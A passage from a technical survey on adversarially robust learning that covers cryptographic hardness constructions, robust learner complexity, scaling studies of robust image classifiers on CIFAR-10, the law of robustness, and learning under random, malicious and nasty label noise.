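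The lower bound applies only to algorithms that use statistical queries. Some problems based on linear equations over finite fields also require exponentially many statistical queries, yet Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. Bubeck and colleagues knew of no other exceptions of this kind, and they expected that no efficient algorithm would solve their own task.

In 2019, Gourdeau and colleagues generalized the added coordinate to any class of rules on bit strings that is hard to learn in the ordinary sense. Their construction repeats each bit of the input 2ρ + 1 times and appends the correct label as a last bit. With 100 bits and ρ = 3, the new strings have 701 bits. Ordinary learning is now trivial because the last bit gives the label. An adversary that can flip ρ bits can falsify the last bit but cannot change the majority in any block of copies, so a robust classifier exists and the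 finite-class bound still applies.

An efficient robust learner for the new task would give an efficient ordinary learner for the original one. The ordinary learner would train on the lengthened examples and, to classify a new input whose label it does not know, append a random last bit. The resulting string differs from the correct one in at most one bit, so a robust classifier labels it correctly, except on the small share of inputs where it makes robust errors. This proof works under both the constant-in-the-ball and the exact-in-the-ball definitions.

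### Pseudorandom strings

Some cryptographic tasks are hard for every efficient algorithm under certain standard assumptions. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) define a classification task in which class 0 consists of random strings and class 1 consists of generator outputs.

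If the seeds have 500 bits and the outputs 1,000, there are at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. Fewer than one string in a billion lies within 100 bit flips of an output. A classifier that gives label 1 to every string within 50 flips of an output is therefore almost never wrong, even after an adversary flips up to 50 bits. But no efficient algorithm can compute this classifier, or any other that does noticeably better than guessing, even without an adversary.

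For learning alone to be the obstacle, the classifier must be easy to compute once the learner has found it. Bubeck and colleagues therefore use a generator with a trapdoor, a secret key that makes its outputs easy to recognize. The key is the two prime factors of a large number. By the finite-class bound, the number of examples needed is proportional to the length of the key. Finding the classifier is hard under the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is roughly that squares modulo a number are hard to recognize without knowing its factors. Ordinary learning is just as hard in this version, and again becomes easy when an extra coordinate reveals the label.

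Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, pointed out that the classifier in this construction is efficient only against a constant number of flips. The key lets it recognize only exact outputs, so it has to try undoing every possible combination of flips. For 1,000 bits, there are about 167 million combinations of up to three flips and more than 10²³ of up to ten.

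Degwekar and colleagues solved this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a decoder can recover the original string after some flips. In their task, a secret key selects a function F that assigns a bit to every string x, and without the key these bits look random. A class 0 example encodes both x and F(x), while a class 1 example encodes x and the opposite bit. Each example also includes its label as a separate, unencoded bit.

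If the adversary erases that last bit, a classifier has to check the encoded bit against F(x). This is hard without the key but easy with it, even if an eighth of all the bits are flipped. The construction requires only the minimal assumption of cryptography, that there exist one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

Suppose the key has 128 bits. If functions with different keys agree on half of all inputs, as random functions would, then 135 examples are enough to identify the right key with probability above 99 percent. But trying every key at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

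Robust learning is hard in all the tasks below, but ordinary learning is hard in only half of them.

| Task | Ordinary learning | Efficient robust classifier | Hardness applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden subspace | Hard | Exists | Statistical queries |
| Hidden subspace plus label | Easy | Exists | Statistical queries |
| Generator without a trapdoor | Hard | Does not exist | All efficient algorithms |
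| Generator with a trapdoor | Hard | Exists for a constant number of flips | All efficient algorithms |
| Generator with a trapdoor plus label | Easy | Exists for a constant number of flips | All efficient algorithms |
| Encoded function plus label | Easy | Exists for flips in an eighth of the bits | All efficient algorithms |

### How many runs of RERM a learner needs

Even if each run of RERM is fast, a robust learner may need many runs. Bagging uses on the order of d* + log(1/δ) runs, where d* is the dual VC dimension. Montasser proved that some classes with the largest possible d*, 2^(d+1) − 1, require at least d* runs, however many examples the learner has. With fewer runs, the learner's robust error exceeds 20 percent with probability at least 1/3. The minimum is 2,047 runs for d = 10 and 2.1 billion for d = 30. This result applies to learners that do not know the class in advance and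 learn about it only from the classifiers that RERM returns.

The case d = 1, where two runs are too few, shows how the proof works. H contains a huge number of classifiers, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Every point has a correct label, 1 or −1, and at most one classifier in H gets it wrong. The adversary can replace an input with any of a large set of points with the same label. For almost every classifier, this set includes a point the classifier gets wrong. Only the target classifier is right on every point the adversary can use. However many examples the learner has, Montasser makes H so large that many other classifiers also fit them, and RERM is unlikely to return the target.

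Suppose the two runs return f₃ and f₈. Let P be a point with correct label 1 that f₃ gets wrong, and let Q be a point with correct label −1 that f₈ gets wrong.

| Point | f₃ | f₈ | All other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The two returned classifiers cannot distinguish P from Q, although the target gives these points opposite labels. The inputs come in many separate blocks, and the construction shuffles the points at random within each block. In a block that did not occur in training, the learner may be able to identify the pair but not which point is P and which is Q. Montasser calls this missing bit the orientation.

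The adversary can use P if the test label is 1 and Q if it is −1. Whatever labels the learner gives the two points, it is wrong in two of the four equally likely combinations of test label and orientation, so its expected robust error is close to one half. RERM's choice of classifiers could reveal something about the orientations, but Montasser uses so many blocks that it reveals a negligible amount about each one.

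A third classifier, say f₅, removes the ambiguity. At most one of the three is wrong at any point, so their majority vote is always right. For general d, up to 2^d − 1 classifiers can be wrong at the same point. After 2^(d+1) − 2 runs, half of the returned classifiers can be wrong at P and the other half at Q, so the learner faces the same ambiguity. With one more classifier, the majority is right everywhere.

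Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved that in ordinary learning, a vote among three ERM classifiers is enough for every class of finite VC dimension. That vote may be wrong at some points as long as they rarely come up. An adversary can look for those points, so a robust vote must be right at every perturbation of most inputs.

A learner that has only a non-robust learning algorithm can use it to build a substitute for RERM. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro add every perturbation of the training examples to the training set, then boost the non-robust algorithm until a majority vote of the resulting predictors classifies every example and perturbation correctly. With N perturbations per example, the number of calls to the algorithm grows with log² N, and some problems require at least order log N calls. But the method lists every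 perturbation, so its running time still grows at least linearly with N.

### Classes with efficient robust learners

For many natural classes, the dual VC dimension d* is much smaller than in the worst case. According to Montasser, it equals the VC dimension d for halfspaces and is at most polynomial in d for feed-forward networks with threshold units. Bagging then needs a moderate number of runs of robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), and the main question is whether each run is efficient.

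For halfspaces, a single run of RERM generalizes, so bagging is unnecessary. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, showed how to run it efficiently in the realizable setting. If two weight vectors both label an altered input correctly, so does any weighted average of them. The weight vectors that make no robust training errors therefore form a convex set.

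The ellipsoid method, a standard optimization algorithm, can search such a set. It keeps a region that contains the solutions and tests the center of that region. If the center fails at some perturbation, that perturbation rules out half the region, and the method continues with a smaller region that encloses the other half. This takes on the order of k²b rounds, where k is the number of coordinates and b is the number of bits needed to write down the numbers involved.

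U(x) may be infinite, because each test needs only one perturbation at which the current halfspace fails. If the adversary can change every coordinate by up to r, the worst perturbation follows directly from the signs of the weights. For other convex sets, a separation oracle is enough. This is an efficient procedure that checks whether a point belongs to U(x) and, if not, returns a plane that separates the point from the set. Montasser and colleagues also proved that any efficient method for computing a halfspace's robust errors can be used to build an approximate separation oracle, so the condition is close to necessary.

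Their second algorithm handles random label errors at any rate below one half, but its guarantee covers slightly smaller perturbations than the true halfspace withstands. In the fully agnostic setting, learning halfspaces is intractable even without an adversary.

Quadratic classifiers, which test whether a polynomial of degree 2 is positive, are a less contrived case where the adversary does cause the computational hardness. Without an adversary, a learner can treat products of coordinates as extra coordinates and fit a halfspace. But Montasser and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that RERM is intractable for these classifiers if the adversary can change every coordinate slightly. The proof assumes NP ≠ RP, a standard conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. Finding the worst perturbation means optimizing a quadratic function over a box, a well-known hard problem.

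### Whether natural tasks could be this hard

The three tasks in the table where ordinary learning is easy look artificial, because in each one the label is both hidden in a complicated pattern and given openly. Degwekar and colleagues have a task that avoids this. Class 0 consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and class 1 consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. An ordinary learner can work out the code by solving linear equations, and can even generate new examples. A few random bit flips introduce errors into the equations, and robust learning then becomes as hard as solving noisy linear equations, which cryptographers believe is intractable. This task is still very different from classifying photographs. Bubeck and colleagues called hardness for natural distributions the most important question for their explanation, and noted that there is no agreed definition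 of a natural distribution of images.

Ordinary learning also has cryptographically hard tasks. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant built one from pseudorandom functions, yet long afterwards neural networks still learned to classify photographs well. The existence of a hard task is therefore weak evidence that a natural task is hard.

Degwekar and colleagues give a more specific reason for optimism. Suppose that a task has an efficient robust classifier, that no efficient learner can find one, and that a single efficient attack defeats every classifier efficient learners produce. If this attack is applied to inputs from both classes, the robust classifier can still tell the two resulting distributions apart, but no efficient algorithm can learn to do so. Any such pair of distributions that can be sampled efficiently can be used to construct a one-way function, and therefore secret-key encryption.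 Under further conditions, the task also yields a weak form of public-key encryption. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if image classification were a source of cryptography, so they suggest that natural tasks with a robust classifier probably have an efficient learning algorithm that nobody has found yet.

This argument relies heavily on the single attack. Making that attack efficient may be the easier part. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that when inputs have n independent coordinates, a polynomial-time attack can fool any classifier with a constant error rate on almost every input by changing about √n coordinates. These attacks depend on the classifier, however. Altered images tend to fool several networks, but this is much weaker than one attack that defeats them all. Degwekar and colleagues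 acknowledge that their strict definition of hardness weakens this result. They also warn that polynomial time is a coarse standard, and an algorithm that meets it may still be far too slow for large images.

Even artificial tasks can rule out a general guarantee of efficient robust learning. In the task with the 128-bit key, the class has a VC dimension of at most 128, so the 2026 theorems apply and a modest number of examples is enough. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can find a robust classifier for every such task as the keys grow longer. An efficient method with a guarantee must therefore use some property of the class, the data or the perturbations, as the ellipsoid method does for halfspaces.

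## Image classifiers: measured effects of data and model size

No theorem gives how many photographs a robust classifier needs, so researchers have measured how accuracy under attack changes with the training set. Schmidt and colleagues did this in 2018 alongside their theorem on Gaussian clusters. They drew nested random subsets of increasing size from MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and trained networks on every subset. They then attacked each network with 20 gradient steps and recorded the best accuracy any network reached for each subset size and attack strength.

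On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more training images than reaching it on unaltered images. SVHN, with more than 600,000 images, was large enough for both accuracies to level off. Accuracy on unaltered images leveled off with far fewer images than accuracy under attack.

A network trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set classified nearly all 50,000 of those images correctly, even under attack. On test images, it classified about 87 percent correctly without an attack but only 47 percent with one, which was then the best published result. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the dataset might be too small to train a standard network robustly.

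Their digit experiments, however, showed that the number of training images required depends heavily on the learner. They replaced the network's first layer with a fixed filter that produces two copies of the image. One copy ignores pixel values smaller than the permitted change, and the other keeps only nearly white pixels. With this filter, networks needed far fewer training images to reach the same robust accuracy. The filter alone came close to the best robustness then known against changes of up to a tenth of the pixel range.

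### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that part of the 2018 result on CIFAR-10 came from training for too long. They repeated an experiment by Mądry and colleagues and tracked the robust test error (the error on attacked test images) throughout training. After 100 passes over the data, they cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The robust test error fell to 43.2 percent shortly afterwards, then rose to 51.4 percent by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

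Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs.

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
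| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

In an adversarially trained network, the final weights come closer to minimizing the robust empirical risk than earlier weights do, but they make a worse classifier. This rarely happens in ordinary training of large networks, where practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

Most of the preceding two years' apparent progress over plain adversarial training disappeared when that training was stopped early. TRADES, a method that balances ordinary and robust error, had a reported robust error of 43.4 percent. Rice and colleagues matched this with plain adversarial training by stopping it at the best moment. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6 percent. They used the test set to pick the best moment, so the lowest errors in the table are slightly optimistic.

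Penalties on large weights, smoother learning-rate schedules and standard image augmentation did no better than early stopping. Only adding unlabeled images could beat it, but the robust error then varied widely from one pass over the training data to the next. Larger networks were more accurate but still overfitted.

### Training on generated images

Later papers mostly measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. By this measure, the best network in 2020 reached 57.1 percent when trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 65.9 percent with extra photographs from the internet. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) closed this gap without new photographs.

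They first used the original 50,000 images to train an ordinary classifier and a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The diffusion model produced millions of new images, and the classifier labeled them. They then trained a robust network on a mixture of original and generated images, and it reached 66.1 percent.

Even a very crude generator helped. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training images of each class and drew a million extremely blurry samples from these distributions. Replacing a fifth of each training batch with these samples raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, but robust accuracy fell when they made up more than half of the batch.

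They argue that a sufficiently large network can benefit from unrealistic images if the labeling classifier is accurate on realistic images, the generator does not produce images that fool this classifier, and every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing. These conditions are idealized, and in practice image quality matters a great deal. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept almost the same procedure but used a newer diffusion model. The table compares results for one large architecture on CIFAR-10.

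| Generated images | Diffusion model | Passes | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 100 million | Older | 2,000 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 1 million | Newer | 400 | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| 5 million | Newer | 800 | 92.6% | 67.9% |
| 50 million | Newer | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Wang and colleagues report that a million images from the newer model improved robustness nearly as much as 100 million from the older one, although people can't tell the two kinds apart. They also report that robust overfitting disappeared. The networks given more images also trained for longer, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of images.

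The diffusion models had seen only the 50,000 training images, so their output contains no further information about the source of those images. In PAC terms, the diffusion model and the adversarial training together form one learner with a sample of 50,000. This learner's success shows that 50,000 images are enough for a robust accuracy of about 70 percent, and that earlier networks fell short because of how they learned. The design of diffusion models does build in general knowledge about images, the kind of prior knowledge that Schmidt and colleagues had said could avoid their lower bound.

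*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) improves adversarial training further by making the classifier's internal representations more like those of a diffusion model.

### A predicted ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained eight networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. By varying the generator, they also varied the quality of the images. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images,

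loss = A/p^α + B/n^β + E,

where p is the number of parameters and n the number of generated images. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Both B and E fall as image quality improves. The formula also predicted the losses for two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had not used in fitting it.

With good training images, the best use of ten times more computation is to make both the network and the dataset about three times larger. The previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters did about one point better with the same amount of computation because it trained on more images. The largest network in the study reached 73.7 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7 percent on unaltered images. Its training set included 300 million different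 generated images, and training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90 percent, even with perfect images. Matching human performance, also estimated at about 90 percent, would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. This prediction extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times the compute of the largest training run, and it covers only one type of network and one training method. Changing the diffusion model changed the curve, and a better learner could change it too.

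To compare people with the best network, three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the network got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four could recognize the original class. In 39 percent of these, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5 percent and the human estimate to 96.5 percent.

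The 727 images are 7 percent of the test set, a rough estimate of how often a change of 8/255 per pixel alters the true label. The assumption that small changes preserve labels is therefore only approximately true for this benchmark. On the invalid images, a classifier that correctly labels what the altered image shows is still counted as wrong, so the lowest achievable robust error is probably above zero. The estimate comes from three people on one team. The attack was aimed at the network, and one designed to mislead people could invalidate more images.

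### Robust accuracy in 2026

The network from 2024 still ranked first on CIFAR-10 in April 2026 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first in June. On CIFAR-100, the network of Wang and colleagues led with 42.7 percent.

MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations inside a trained network, seemed to do better. It scored 75.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and 44.8 percent on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the method lowered these scores to 73.1 and 42.3 percent. An apparent gain of a point or two may therefore reflect a weakness of the attack.

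*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The first two accuracies in the table are averages over all robust networks on the leaderboard, including old ones. The last column covers only the networks for which Bunzel found a published result for exactly the same architecture.

| Benchmark | Robust networks | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
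|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.7 percent accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary network. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on generated images raised accuracy on unaltered images by eight points, so at least part of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 came from poor generalization and was avoidable.

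### What the curves measure

PAC sample complexity is the number of examples the best learner needs on the worst distribution, whereas an experiment on photographs tests a few learners on one distribution. If a network reaches some robust accuracy with n images, then n images are enough for that accuracy, provided that no stronger attack would lower it. A network's failure doesn't show that n images are too few, because a better learner might succeed with the same data.

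Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 47 to 73.7 percent without outside images, even though the later figure was measured against a stronger attack. The dataset's 50,000 images have not changed, so this increase does not measure the effect of more real examples. Schmidt and colleagues measured that effect by training on subsets of the data, but with the methods of 2018.

Studies of scale also change several variables at once. Each additional generated image requires more computation, and a larger network requires more per image. Bartoldson and colleagues varied network size and dataset size separately, so they could estimate how to divide a fixed amount of computation between the two, but their n is the number of generated images.

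Some studies do not measure worst-case robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the average success rate of attacks falls by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. That average covers random perturbations, masks over parts of the image and two collections of distorted or stylized images. None of these involves a search for the most damaging small change, so the trend is weak evidence of how accuracy under AutoAttack changes with model size.

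### The law of robustness

Theory offers one reason why robust networks may have to be large. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L · (distance between x and z)

for every pair of inputs x and z. It measures the steepest slope anywhere, so a small L means that no small change to an input can change the output much.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered functions that fit n noisy examples. Let D be the number of input coordinates and p the number of adjustable parameters, and scale the inputs to a length of about 1. The noise level is the average squared error that remains even for the best possible prediction. If a function's average squared error on the training set is below the noise level by a fixed amount, it has fitted some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, with high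 probability, every such function has

L ≥ √(nD/p),

up to constants and logarithms. A function with a constant L therefore needs about nD parameters, while about n are enough to fit the examples without any limit on L.

Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so nD is about 154 million for 50,000 noisy examples. With 50,000 parameters, the bound on L is about 55, so the output can change from −1 to 1 when the input moves by less than 4 percent of its length. With 154 million parameters, the bound falls to 1 and no longer requires the function to be steep.

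The proof relies on isoperimetry, a form of the concentration of measure that also appeared in the lower bound for halfspaces. Here, it means a function with Lipschitz constant L is close to its average on all but a fraction of about e^(−D/L²) of inputs. Suppose each label is 1 or −1, chosen by a coin toss. A fixed function's average cannot be close to both 1 and −1, so the function takes at least one of these values with probability at most about e^(−D/L²). About half the examples have that label, so the function fits all n examples with probability at most about e^(−nD/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

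By a union bound, the chance that at least one of N functions fits is at most N·e^(−nD/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least about nD/ln N. A class with p parameters contains infinitely many functions, but a fine grid of parameter values approximates all of them. For such a grid, ln N is about p times a logarithm, and substituting p for ln N gives the law. The grid argument requires the parameters to be bounded and the function to change gradually with them.

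The law cannot be improved by much, because about nD parameters can store all the examples and place a smooth bump of the right height at each one. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are about 1.4 apart, so a bump of radius 1 around one example does not affect the function's value at the others. The resulting function is smooth and fits the data perfectly, but it gives 0 on almost every new input. Smoothness and a good fit therefore do not guarantee accuracy, with or without an adversary.

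A function with a large L may be steep in only a few places, so most inputs need not be vulnerable. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data even if its average squared slope is exponentially small. The law also assumes that the function fits noise, which they say early stopping can avoid. They connect this to experiments by Rice and colleagues, in which early stopping improved robustness.

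Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues, in which robust test accuracy jumped from about 10 to 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 percent at 3 million. The law predicts 1 million to 10 million parameters if the digits vary in only 15 to 150 meaningful directions. For ImageNet, they similarly estimated 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times more than robust networks had at the time. They call these comparisons highly speculative, because the number of meaningful directions is a guess and the law is not about robust test accuracy.

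### Extensions of the law

For three-layer networks, the law of robustness requires bounded parameters, since Bubeck and Sellke found a counterexample with unbounded ones. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved that the law holds for two-layer networks without this bound if their units are piecewise linear, as in most modern networks. A two-layer network with m units has p ≈ mD parameters, so the law becomes L ≥ √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. A smooth fit therefore needs about one unit per example.

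Shmalo's proof uses the kinks in such a function. Each unit bends the function along a flat surface. Bends along different surfaces cannot cancel at a typical point, so the slope jumps there by an amount that depends on a single unit. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, the jump is at most 2L. The function can then be rewritten with bounded weights, however large the original ones were, and the grid argument applies.

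Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, relaxed the isoperimetry assumption to include distributions with heavier tails, such as those with independent coordinates whose density falls off exponentially. The original rate still holds if p times a logarithmic factor is at most 61n. Smooth fitting usually involves far more parameters, and in that range Peter's bound weakens to about n√D/p. The bound then requires only about n√D parameters for a smooth fit, which is 2.8 million in the CIFAR-10 example instead of 154 million. Peter also showed that the weaker bound is the right one for some distributions when p is extremely large relative to n.

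A classifier that outputs only labels has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps at the boundary between classes. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different prediction. It considers a finite class H with ln|H| = p, n training examples and D input coordinates. When p is at least n and D is large, it proves that a classifier whose training error is clearly below the lowest true error in the class has an average distance of at most about √(p/(nD)). For D = 3,072 and p = n, this bound is about 1/55. A small average distance means that typical inputs are close to the boundary, which a large Lipschitz constant does not show. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had both larger average distances and higher test accuracy.

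Bubeck and Sellke had left open how the law relates to robust generalization, the question of whether low robust error on the training set carries over to new inputs. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, studied this for squared error. Let σ² be the noise level, T the average squared error on the unaltered training set and ρ the distance by which the adversary can move an input. Attacks on the training set can raise the error to at most (√T + Lρ)², while the robust error on new inputs is at least σ². The gap between them is therefore at least

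σ² − (√T + Lρ)².

If σ² = 0.04, T = 0, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.03. Without an adversary, the same formula gives 0.04. The guaranteed gap therefore comes from fitting noise and does not show that robustness makes generalization harder.

More and colleagues then derived a lower bound on L of order n^(1/D), which Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) had already proved for arbitrary bounded data in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. For 50,000 images with 3,072 coordinates, n^(1/D) is 1.004, so the bound barely constrains L for photographs. When More and colleagues restricted the analysis to functions with small robust error, the bound also depended on ρ. This gives a first link between the law and the adversary's strength, but no estimate of how many images or parameters a robust network needs.

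## Corrupted training data: when more examples do not help

The adversaries so far altered only test inputs. An adversary that corrupts the training data can cause error that no number of examples removes. Suppose the true rule is some classifier c in H, and a fraction η of the training examples is corrupt. The learner's error is still the probability that it disagrees with c on a fresh, unaltered input. The benefit of more data depends on who picks the corrupt examples and how they may be altered.

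### Random label errors

In the mildest model, which Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, introduced, each label flips independently with probability η below 1/2. A classifier with true error e disagrees with a noisy label if exactly one of the two is wrong, which has probability

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + e(1 − 2η).

On average, the true rule still disagrees with the fewest labels, but by a smaller margin. At η = 0.4, it disagrees with 40 percent of the labels, and a classifier with an error of 5 percent disagrees with 41 percent.

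To see what this costs, look only at the inputs on which these two classifiers differ. Without noise, the first such input exposes the bad one. At η = 0.4, the label there matches the true rule only 60 percent of the time, and telling a 60–40 split from a 40–60 split takes on the order of 1/(1 − 2η)² = 25 inputs. More exactly, the chance that a classifier with error ε or more has no more disagreements than the true rule is at most

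e^(−εn(√(1−η) − √η)²),

which becomes the familiar e^(−εn) when η is zero. The finite-class bound therefore grows by a factor between 1/(1 − 2η)² and twice that. For the 102 whole-number thresholds of the blood test at ε = δ = 0.05, it rises from 153 examples to about 7,500 at η = 0.4, and to about 760,000 at η = 0.49. Any accuracy remains within reach as long as η is below 1/2.

### Malicious noise

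In the malicious noise model, which Valiant proposed in 1985, chance still decides which examples are corrupt, but an adversary may replace each of those with any input and any label. The adversary knows the true rule, the data distribution and the learner. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that for practically every class, no learner can then guarantee an error below ε unless

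η < ε/(1 + ε).

For ε = 0.05 the limit is 4.76 percent.

The proof uses two classifiers in H that agree on an input v and disagree on an input u. Input u has probability 5 percent and v has probability 95 percent, and the adversary always inserts u with the wrong label. With η at the limit, a sample of 10,500 examples contains about 500 fakes and 10,000 genuine examples, of which about 500 are u with the correct label. So u appears about equally often with each label, whichever classifier is the true rule, and a larger sample only brings the split closer to even. Whatever label the learner gives u, its error is 5 percent under one of the two rules. Kearns and Li's learner requests positive and negative examples separately, so their version needs four inputs, but the argument is the same.

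Equivalently, the theorem implies that malicious noise at rate η forces an error of at least η/(1 − η). For a target error ε, the noise rate must therefore stay below ε/(1 + ε), and the number of examples needed grows rapidly as η approaches this limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that for classes of large VC dimension d, choosing the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest examples can require at least dε/Δ² examples, where Δ is the distance of η from the limit, so halving Δ quadruples this bound.

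Learners that see only positive examples tolerate far less corruption. For conjunctions of n yes-or-no variables, Kearns and Li lowered the limit to ε/(n − 1), or about one corrupt example in 2,000 when n = 100 and ε = 0.05. If the true conjunction is a single variable unknown to the learner, the adversary can insert the input in which only that variable is 0, falsely labeled positive. The learner then sees all 100 inputs with exactly one 0 equally often and cannot tell which is fake.

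### Nasty noise

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, let the adversary see the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace, up to a share of about η. This doubles the error the adversary can force. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, η is 5 percent, and two possible rules disagree only on an input u of probability 10 percent. The adversary flips the label on 500 of the 1,000 copies of u, and the learner again faces an even split. Each change removes a correct label for u and adds a wrong one, whereas most malicious fakes replace examples of v. The error is now at least 2η, or 10 percent, and minimizing disagreements comes close to that.

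The agnostic guarantees bring the learner's error within ε of that of the best classifier in H, but only on data with the same corruption as the training set. If a share η of the labels is corrupted, a classifier that disagrees with a share η of all the labels in that data can disagree with the true rule on a share 2η of the inputs.

In both lower bounds the learner had to commit to one label for u. If it tosses a coin at u instead, it is wrong only half the time under either rule. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, worked out the best possible errors for such randomized classifiers. These are the errors that remain with unlimited data when η is 5 percent:

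| Corruption | Best deterministic classifier | Best randomized classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | 0% | 0% |
| Malicious noise | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Nasty noise | 10% | 7.5% |
| Nasty noise, known input distribution | 10% | 5% |
| Nasty noise in labels only | 10% | 5% |

For malicious noise, Blanc's learner uses on the order of d/ε² examples to get within ε of its limit. It mixes majority votes of up to seven members of H. Blanc proved that mixing the members themselves is not enough, so improper learning is essential here too. To benefit from the fourth row, the learner can use about d/ε⁴ unlabeled inputs, up to logarithmic factors, instead of a full description of the input distribution, provided that the adversary has not tampered with them.

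The coin tosses help only because u is so common. If each individual input is rare, a deterministic classifier can fix the outcome of each coin toss in advance and do about as well.

With unlimited computing time and an unknown input distribution, the lowest error under nasty noise is about twice that under malicious noise for deterministic classifiers and about three times for randomized ones. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that, for efficient learners, the gap depends on whether the learner must handle every input distribution. When it must, and the noise rate is η, an efficient learner with error τ under malicious noise can be converted into an efficient learner with error of about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. If τ is η/(1 − η), the lowest deterministic error under malicious noise, this gives 2η, the lowest deterministic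 error under nasty noise.

For a fixed input distribution, the gap between the malicious and nasty noise rates that efficient algorithms can tolerate can be arbitrarily large. If one-way functions exist and inputs are uniformly distributed bit strings, then for every ratio r there is a class that an efficient algorithm learns to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm learns to even 51 percent accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

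The gap is smaller for learners that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding the same input once with each label never changes their output. A fake example with the opposite label then cancels a genuine one. A malicious adversary can therefore imitate one nasty replacement by adding two fakes, one that cancels the genuine example and one that takes its place. Blanc and colleagues proved that a learner of this kind that withstands malicious noise at rate η yields one that withstands nasty noise at any rate below η/2. Other learners can do better against malicious noise, because they can infer from a contradictory pair that the adversary supplied at least one of the two examples.

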